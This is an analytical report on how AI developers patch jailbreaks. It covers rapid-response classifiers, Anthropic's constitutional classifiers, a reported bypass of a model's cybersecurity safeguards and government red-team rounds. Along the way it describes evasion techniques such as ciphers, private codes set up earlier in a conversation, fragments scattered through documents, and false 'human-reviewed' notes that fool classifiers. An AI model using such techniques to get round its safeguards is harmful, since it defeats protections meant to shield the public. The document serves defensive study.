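The right-hand column lists new variants of known attack families. Some differ considerably from the original, as Morse code does from a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, but others barely differ, such as a many-shot prompt with more shots. Because the defense in each trial had examples of every strategy in the table, the benchmark can show that a patch works against other variants in the same family, but not that examples of Crescendo would help against a cipher.

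#### Five defenses compared

In one of the five defenses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a blocklist. It read each attack and wrote a text pattern to match it, with up to five tries to correct a pattern that missed the attack or caught a harmless prompt. After one example of each strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. They did much worse on the modified versions, as one would expect of a method that matches only text.

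The embedding classifier converts each prompt into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then uses a simple statistical model to separate attacks from harmless prompts. It also became much less effective against the modified attacks. The few-shot guard lost less of its effectiveness. It gives Llama Guard the five known attacks most similar to the prompt it is classifying, without changing the model's parameters.

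The defensive suffix was a reminder about the rules that a language model wrote and the system added to the end of the user's message. It was the only method that sometimes worked better on modified attacks than on familiar ones. It also outperformed the text patterns and the fine-tuned classifier when the researchers gave each method only the original examples. But it barely improved when they added the invented attacks, and the other two overtook it.

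The best method was to fine-tune Llama Guard itself. With one example of each attack strategy, this cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on modified ones.

Most of that gain depended on the invented attacks. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against a classifier trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time against one trained on 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers repeated the original examples to make the two training sets the same size, so the improvement must have come from variety. Using a more capable model to write the attacks mattered less. The fine-tuned classifier failed about 40% less often when the strongest model wrote the attacks than when the weakest did, though failures didn't fall steadily as the models improved, and the other methods hardly benefited.

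#### The cost in false positives

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier, whose threshold the researchers had reset to keep refusals level. They acknowledge that this may be partly because the classifier was trained on other WildChat prompts and so had learned what they look like.

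WildChat is also an easy test. The version they used had already been filtered for inappropriate content, so few prompts near the boundary could have remained. Peng and colleagues also trained their classifier without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The same omission made a model in the WildTeaming experiments refuse far too much, and their benchmark would not have revealed this fault in their classifier.

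#### When a fast repair is too late

The method depends on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a jailbroken answer, but only after sending it to the user. This delay is tolerable if an attacker needs many answers over weeks. If a single answer could cause great harm, the repair comes too late, and the researchers advise against relying on rapid response alone.

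Their experiment also exposed a weakness in classifiers that are language models. Ordinary many-shot attacks never got past Llama Guard, so the researchers added a sentence to each invented message stating that the message was safe. Llama Guard then classified the messages as safe often enough for the attack to work. The researchers also warn that an attacker who knows how a developer updates its defenses may design attacks to get around that procedure, but they did not test this.

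### Writing the rules first

Unlike rapid response, which starts from an attack, the method of Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should allow and forbid. Their chemistry example allows explanations of high-school chemistry and of the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

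A language model without safety training then writes thousands of questions and answers in each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, and a model given descriptions of those techniques writes further attacks. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. To change what the classifiers block, they edit the list and generate the data again. Sharma and colleagues say this let them fix weaknesses quickly during development without collecting examples by hand.

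They trained two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The second has a harder job because it has to stop a harmful answer partway through, while each label in its training data describes a complete answer. Let z_t be its raw score after t tokens, and σ the function that turns a raw score into a probability. During training, the classifier's prediction at that point is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

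The first term is the current score and the second is the highest score so far. Once the system has cut off an answer, a lower score later can't restore it, so the highest score is what matters to the user. But training on the maximum alone is unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. The researchers therefore started with ω at zero and raised it to one over the first three quarters of training.

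The last step is to choose a threshold for each of the two classifiers. The developers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point.

#### Two versions with different strengths

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. About 183 actively participated. The researchers estimated, partly from self-reported data, that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions.

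One reported jailbreak at first appeared to succeed completely. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the cause, which was a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Many of the better attacks reworded a question until it sounded innocent, or drew out an answer so long that the automated grader gave it points for its volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. That seems fair for the padded answers, but an innocent rewording that still gets a useful answer is an ordinary jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also concede that some harmful information got out.

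The prototype refused too much, about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects and new thresholds. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. False positives rose more on questions about chemistry.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the later version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training data, while Claude's own safety training stopped 14%. Some of those techniques were entirely new, which is mildly encouraging about attacks from other families. But people had spent their thousands of hours of attacks on an earlier version that was unusable as a product. The later version was usable and had a low refusal rate, but in the published tests it had faced only a fixed set of prompts.

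Anthropic soon filled some of this gap with a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a system with similar classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Even after finding a method that worked on seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours for the last, so none had found a prompt that a beginner could simply copy.

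Anthropic also argues that the successful attacks revealed less than an unguarded model would, and says the unguarded model consistently scored much higher. Its figures support this for seven of the eight questions. On the remaining question, the successful attacks averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model averaged 4.4. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the figures don't show how much detail they could have obtained with more effort.

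### Updating the classifiers in production

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included classifiers built from written rules, which at first covered only biological weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic describes reinforcing these classifiers within "days to weeks" through rapid response, using invented variants of each reported attack.

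Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. It also checks past conversations with classifiers that are slower and more accurate than the live ones. These run too late to block an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed and supply examples for the next update.

Adjusting Anthropic's classifiers often takes one to ten days. If an attack reveals a basic flaw in the design, the company expects to need weeks or months to build a different defense.

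Anthropic tested the faster kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier attacks on the prototype. It split the prompts into two halves by date, trained a classifier on invented variants of the first half, and tested it on the second half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is a better test than Peng and colleagues' benchmark in one respect, since people wrote the later attacks without designing them as variants of the earlier ones. But both sets came from the same bounty programme, and many of the later attacks probably came from the same participants working on the same ten questions. More importantly, the people who wrote the second half never faced the repaired classifier, whereas a real attacker would find that an old method had failed and change it. If the halves were equal, about 40 of the 8,000 later prompts would still have worked, and such an attacker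 would build on those.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Putting it into production could add days. Anthropic allows one to ten days, so most of that time must be spent on other work, such as understanding the report, deciding how serious it is, and releasing the new version safely.

After the repair, the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had started to block more biology in general. Anthropic thought that adding equally advanced harmless questions would likely help, but reported no result. Both rates are far higher than the fractions of a percent that Anthropic reports for all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. A developer that monitors only the overall rate could easily miss the effect on biologists.

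Anthropic states that it had effective repairs available for every potentially serious jailbreak its testers had found, but it doesn't describe them or give a before-and-after result for any of them, so their grade on the scale used above is "announced without detail". The company also forecasts that a public, highly effective universal jailbreak will exist for no more than about one day in every five to ten. This forecast is useful because in it Anthropic admits that the classifiers will sometimes fail and treats the speed of repair as part of the defense.

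Automating the repair process also gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* found that they can use this process to insert poisoned examples into a classifier's training data.

### When retraining was not enough

In further testing of the first design, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that needed the slower kind of repair. In one, the user scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless document. In the other, the model answered in a code that the user had set up earlier. The answer classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so when the model uses such a code to call a dangerous chemical a food flavouring, the answer looks like a recipe.

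Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack and trained the prompt classifier to block users who tried to set up a code, but attackers still got through. More training might have caught more of them, but a classifier can't classify information it doesn't receive.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a single "exchange classifier" judge the prompt and answer together. This exposes the private code. It also makes scattered questions easier to catch, because the model has to reassemble the pieces in its answer, often in a form that resembles ciphers the classifier can already detect. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifiers did this well without special training.

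The new classifier needed a lot of compute because it used a larger model to read every answer. The next version first screened the traffic with a classifier that needed less compute, and passed on only about a tenth of it. The final version, published in January 2026, replaced that screening classifier with a probe on the main model's activations. For an open model of moderate size, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

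| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly saves computation, but the fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, though that figure came from different classifiers and a different sample of traffic. When they measured the first design alongside the others, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The final version also refused slightly more than the two before it, and its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the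 separate classifiers did.

Attackers found so few vulnerabilities that the evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the exchange classifier were no better than the first design, one would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, but would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. If the final version were no better than the two-stage one, there would still be a nearly even chance of seeing at most one vulnerability. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through. Still, the order of the results fits the reasoning behind the design, and the first design clearly had the highest rate of vulnerabilities.

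Successful attacks also took longer to find against later versions. Four attacks on the first design got the model to answer all eight test questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding such an attack.

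However, bounty hunters are not the most capable attackers. No bounty hunter found an attack that answered all eight questions on the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The final version may have similar weaknesses, though outside testers, including UK AISI and US CAISI, have also attacked various versions of the system.

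#### Training the probe

Like the earlier answer classifier, the probe is trained on labels that describe whole conversations, but it has to make a decision before the conversation ends. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because half the examples that contain it are labelled "harmful". The probe would then tend to interrupt harmless conversations.

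Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. They then give each position t a weight in the training loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even in the conversation that later turns harmful. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The researchers found that averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and that they worked best together.

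Combining the probe's score with a separate classifier's works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, even though the probe and the classifier were trained on similar data. Wording that fools one is therefore less likely to fool the other. The developer has two components to update after a report, but the probe is small and stopped improving after about a quarter of the data.

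### Retraining to block less

A developer can use the same process to make a classifier less strict. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. If the biology classifier fired, the system passed the request to a less capable model, now Opus 5. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful and legitimate work can look alike. For instance, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's launch by weeks or months.

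Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, describing permitted uses in much more detail and asking internal and external experts to comment. It generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In August 2026 it announced that about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to the weaker model in its tests. Users should notice the change most when they ask about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork.

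In its 2025 test, Anthropic took less than an hour to retrain a classifier on a reported jailbreak, so computing time was hardly the obstacle. The developer already knows that the classifier should have blocked a jailbreak prompt, but to reduce false positives, people first have to decide which questions about viruses or poisons are safe to answer. They have to write that down precisely enough for a model to produce thousands of examples of both safe and unsafe questions.

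Anthropic published no attack success rates from before and after the change. The new classifier has a narrower safety margin than the original, which blocked even requests that were almost certainly harmless. The most successful attacks on the 2025 prototype made harmful questions sound innocent, and such questions may now be more likely to get through. Anthropic says it taught the classifier to make finer distinctions, which could have offset this, but outsiders can't tell whether it did from the false-positive figure alone.

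The 85% reduction also does little for professional biologists, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic plans to vet researchers individually before giving them access to Fable 5's abilities in these fields.

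## What did the repair of Claude Fable 5 involve?

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier two months before it loosened the model's biology classifier, and under much more pressure. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around the cybersecurity classifier, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back 19 days later with a new classifier, after reaching a settlement with the government. People who know the case well still disagree about whether Amazon had found a jailbreak.

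### From release to suspension

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general release. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that programmers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

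Somebody claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 almost immediately, and Anthropic disputed the claim (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Amazon's report was separate from that claim. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, gives the best public description of the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had asked her to review it, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

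According to Moussouris, the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security problems, using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, which they did. In several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes.

Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may refer to the same output, because a script that checks whether a fix works often has to trigger the flaw first.

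Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. An official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

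The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic could not have repaired the model in ninety minutes, since it allows one to ten days to adjust a classifier. Withdrawing the model was the only thing it could have done by that Friday's deadline.

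### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day, writing that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks claimed that Amodei refused. In Sacks's view, a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)).

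Other officials went further, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. People outside those conversations cannot determine which account is right.

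The government's legal reason was broader than the jailbreak. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

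In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (S&P Global (2026)). The government may have had evidence beyond Amazon's report, but it hasn't included any in its public statements.

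Anthropic argued that the bypass gave nobody anything new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, called the bypass a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. By 30 June, the company had tested whether other models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

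This is good evidence that Fable 5's answers in Amazon's test were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers used flaws they already knew about, which is a sensible way to check whether a model finds real ones, but success on easy flaws doesn't show what would happen with hard ones. That would require trying the same request on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's announcement reports no such test. If Fable 5 had found and repaired those flaws too, the technique would have given access to the kind of vulnerability-finding that Anthropic most wants to restrict.

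The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, which described everything in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it expects to block on Fable 5, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its description of the report is fair if one judges the output by how easily other models can produce it, but by Anthropic's own list, the classifiers should apparently have blocked at least one of the answers.

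Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak". She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that helps them do so is working as it should. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her and that the report showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

However, attackers can use the same help. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch, because the patch shows where the flaw was. A person who asks a model to fix someone else's code may want only the list of flaws, and the request looks the same either way. Fable 5 had also just refused to review the code, so the technique got the model to give help that its safeguards had been set to withhold. Whether the safeguards should have withheld that help matters more than what the technique is called.

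### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Benign use covers debugging, secure coding and fixing simple or already identified flaws.

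Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two categories. But classifiers make mistakes, especially with requests close to the boundary, so a boundary placed exactly where high-risk requests begin would let some of them through. Anthropic therefore moves the boundary into the safer categories, which means the classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. These requests, blocked only as a precaution, make up the **safety margin**. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

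Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger. Truly dangerous requests score above 70, but the developer sets the classifier to block everything above 40, which leaves a safety margin between 40 and 70. An attacker then finds a rewording that lowers scores by 20 points. A request to look for simple flaws falls from 50 to 30 and gets through. A request for ransomware falls from 80 to 60, so the classifier still blocks it. The attacker has bypassed the safeguard only for requests within the margin, which are not the truly dangerous ones.

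Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor, less serious than both universal jailbreaks and narrow ones that unlock something dangerous.

The argument is sound when more dangerous requests also look more dangerous. It is less convincing for Amazon's technique, because a request to fix some code looks much the same whether the flaw is trivial or would take an expert weeks to find. The difference may not be apparent until the model has done the work. Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's output, so they might catch a difficult vulnerability then, but Amazon's test on easy flaws could not show whether they would.

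### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

This arrangement is odd because Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find every vulnerability in the report that Fable 5 found. A user whose request is blocked can therefore still get the same help with those flaws from the fallback model. The repair can improve security only for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Anthropic says the technique never uncovered any. But the repair did meet the administration's demand, since Sacks had written that the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

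#### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic made this measurement itself and left out most of what a reader would need to interpret it.

It doesn't give the number of attempts Anthropic made. If one of 200 attempts got through, the true failure rate could still plausibly be almost 3%, while 100 of 20,000 would leave much less doubt. There is no figure for the old classifier either, so outsiders can't tell how often the technique worked before the repair.

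The biggest omission is that Anthropic does not say whether its test included paraphrases, other programming languages or requests spread over several messages. Amazon's bypass was itself a change of wording. The old classifier blocked a request to review code but allowed a request to fix it. Anyone trying to get past the new classifier would naturally try another wording.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A filter that recognised only Amazon's wording would be unlikely to do this. The company also told users that the new classifiers would block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic therefore probably stopped many variants by blocking a wider range of requests related to the technique. This is only an inference,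 and it doesn't show how hard the remaining variants are to find.

CAISI's reported opinion is only limited evidence of how well the repair worked. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it doesn't mention the 99% figure. The praise also covers the old safeguards, which had let the technique through, so it can't show how much the new classifier improved them. The praise does conflict with the view that Fable 5's original guardrails were recklessly weak, although CAISI could consistently think that they were strong and that a model this capable needed something stronger.

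#### The settlement

The government relaxed its controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners resume using Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, citing "significant progress" in the talks, but his letter did not mention Fable 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

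The classifier was only part of the agreement. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, said the negotiations took place "outside of public view". Outsiders can't tell how much the repair mattered to the decision to lift the controls, or how many of the 18 days Anthropic needed to build it.

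#### The cost to defenders

Before the repair, Moussouris predicted that any attempt to stop the behaviour would make the model worse for defence. She wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened. Routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and most organisations that need help with it will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign models or ones that anybody can download.

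Anthropic concedes that the change increased false positives, but it has not published the rate for coding requests before or after the change. Moussouris offers no measurement either. A real gain in security would justify a small increase but not a large one, especially if the technique only ever reached flaws that weaker models can find. Anthropic said it would refine the classifiers over the following weeks to reduce false positives.

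There is little evidence about how well the new classifier held up. Three days after the relaunch, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported that a researcher on X claimed to have bypassed it. The claim remains unconfirmed.

### Can a developer simply fix a jailbreak?

Sacks described the problem as easy to resolve, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Moussouris thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic's classifier suggests that both Sacks and Moussouris were partly wrong. If the 99% figure is roughly right, a developer can block this technique within weeks, but only by also blocking some ordinary work that resembles it.

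Stopping every jailbreak is a different task from fixing a reported one. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that no company could supply an unhackable model if a government demanded one. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic likewise said it suspected that no developer could achieve perfect resistance, and that it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Its aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect successful ones quickly. For this purpose, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

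More than 100 security experts and technology executives also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued mainly that other models could find flaws too and that the order took good tools away from defenders. The letter shows how widely the security community opposed the order, but it isn't good evidence of how serious the bypass was. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report when they signed.

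CNAS takes a middle position that seems right. Every model is vulnerable in principle, but developers can make attacks much harder, so a government learns little from the existence of a jailbreak and needs to know how much risk it creates. In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure that risk, and Anthropic had weakened its own position by warning for years about what its models could do. Amodei had said in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of life or death.

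### Grading a jailbreak's severity

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

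| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

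Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

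Amazon's technique could be rated at either end of the scale, depending on its capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is accepted, capability gain is zero and the finding is only informational. But Anthropic has not reported testing whether the technique also works on flaws that no other model can find. If it does, capability gain would be high. The other scores would probably be high too, because the first request was short and plain, although the test scripts took manual work, and newspapers had described the method within days.

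An assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in common software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak.

The scale is meant to help developers decide which repairs to make first. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its announcement sets no deadlines for less serious findings. By Anthropic's assessment, Amazon's report would have been a low priority, but it led to one of the company's most urgent repairs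 because the government assessed it differently.

A shared scale will help only if both sides trust whoever does the scoring. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but objected that the company was trying to write the rules for the whole industry. It also noted that OpenAI was not among the partners listed. CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier. Three roughly match Anthropic's, and the fourth measures whether a jailbreak keeps working through longer conversations and extended work by AI agents.

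CNAS would also have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it, and run it on models from several companies before deciding how to respond. In June, Anthropic did the comparison with other models itself, after the order had taken effect.

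## Do new jailbreaks appear after each repair?

The best test of a repair is for whoever found the jailbreak to attack the system again. Two government bodies, UK AISI and US CAISI, have done this with Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, and both companies have published parts of the results. UK AISI has kept finding new jailbreaks after repairs. Over time, it has needed much more effort to get past biology safeguards, but there is little sign yet of a similar increase for cybersecurity safeguards.

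### Which weakness led to which repair

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the work on the same day in September 2025. Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI, both government bodies, attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI had worked with UK AISI since May on safeguards against biological misuse, including those for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for the user.

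| Developer | What the testers found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | False notes in the text, such as a claim that a human had reviewed it, got it past the classifier | Patched these weaknesses |
| Anthropic | Ciphers and swapped characters hid harmful requests | Improved its detection of disguised text |
| Anthropic | Harmful strings got through in harmless-looking pieces inside a longer text | Made targeted changes to its filters |
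| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that standard detection missed | Restructured its safeguards |
| Anthropic | An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the finding to improve its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation | Changed the product's configuration |
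| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks got past the monitoring system | Improved the monitors and measured them against those jailbreaks |

The false notes resemble the reassuring sentences that fooled Llama Guard in the rapid-response experiments. Anthropic does not say whether its classifiers now ignore all such claims or only the ones the testers used, so the repair may be narrow.

Anthropic makes a much bigger claim about ciphers, that its improved systems can block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". No finite set of tests could establish that, and private codes defeated its first classifier design.

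Anthropic writes that it changed the architecture to deal with the whole class of vulnerability, not just the exploit it had been shown. It doesn't name the new architecture. It could be the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, but Anthropic doesn't say so in the post.

Government testers later built the automated system in the table and used it to produce another effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say whether this one got past the restructured safeguards or an older version. If it was the restructured version, even a repair aimed at a whole class of attacks didn't prevent a new universal jailbreak.

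OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to fixes in policy enforcement, and some to focused training of classifiers. Retraining would not have fixed the configuration faults or the software fault in Anthropic's prototype. But faults like these can be fixed completely, because once all the text passes through moderation, an attacker can't reopen the gap by rewording a request.

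### Four rounds on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that UK AISI began by attacking o3, an older model, protected by an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and patches, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that OpenAI could later reproduce on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven before releasing the product in July 2025.

The card doesn't break the seven down by round. Finding four, then two, then one, then none would have given OpenAI good reason to think few weaknesses remained, while finding two in each of the last three rounds would have suggested the opposite. OpenAI wrote that it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so its claim to have patched all seven seems to have rested on its own checks at that point.

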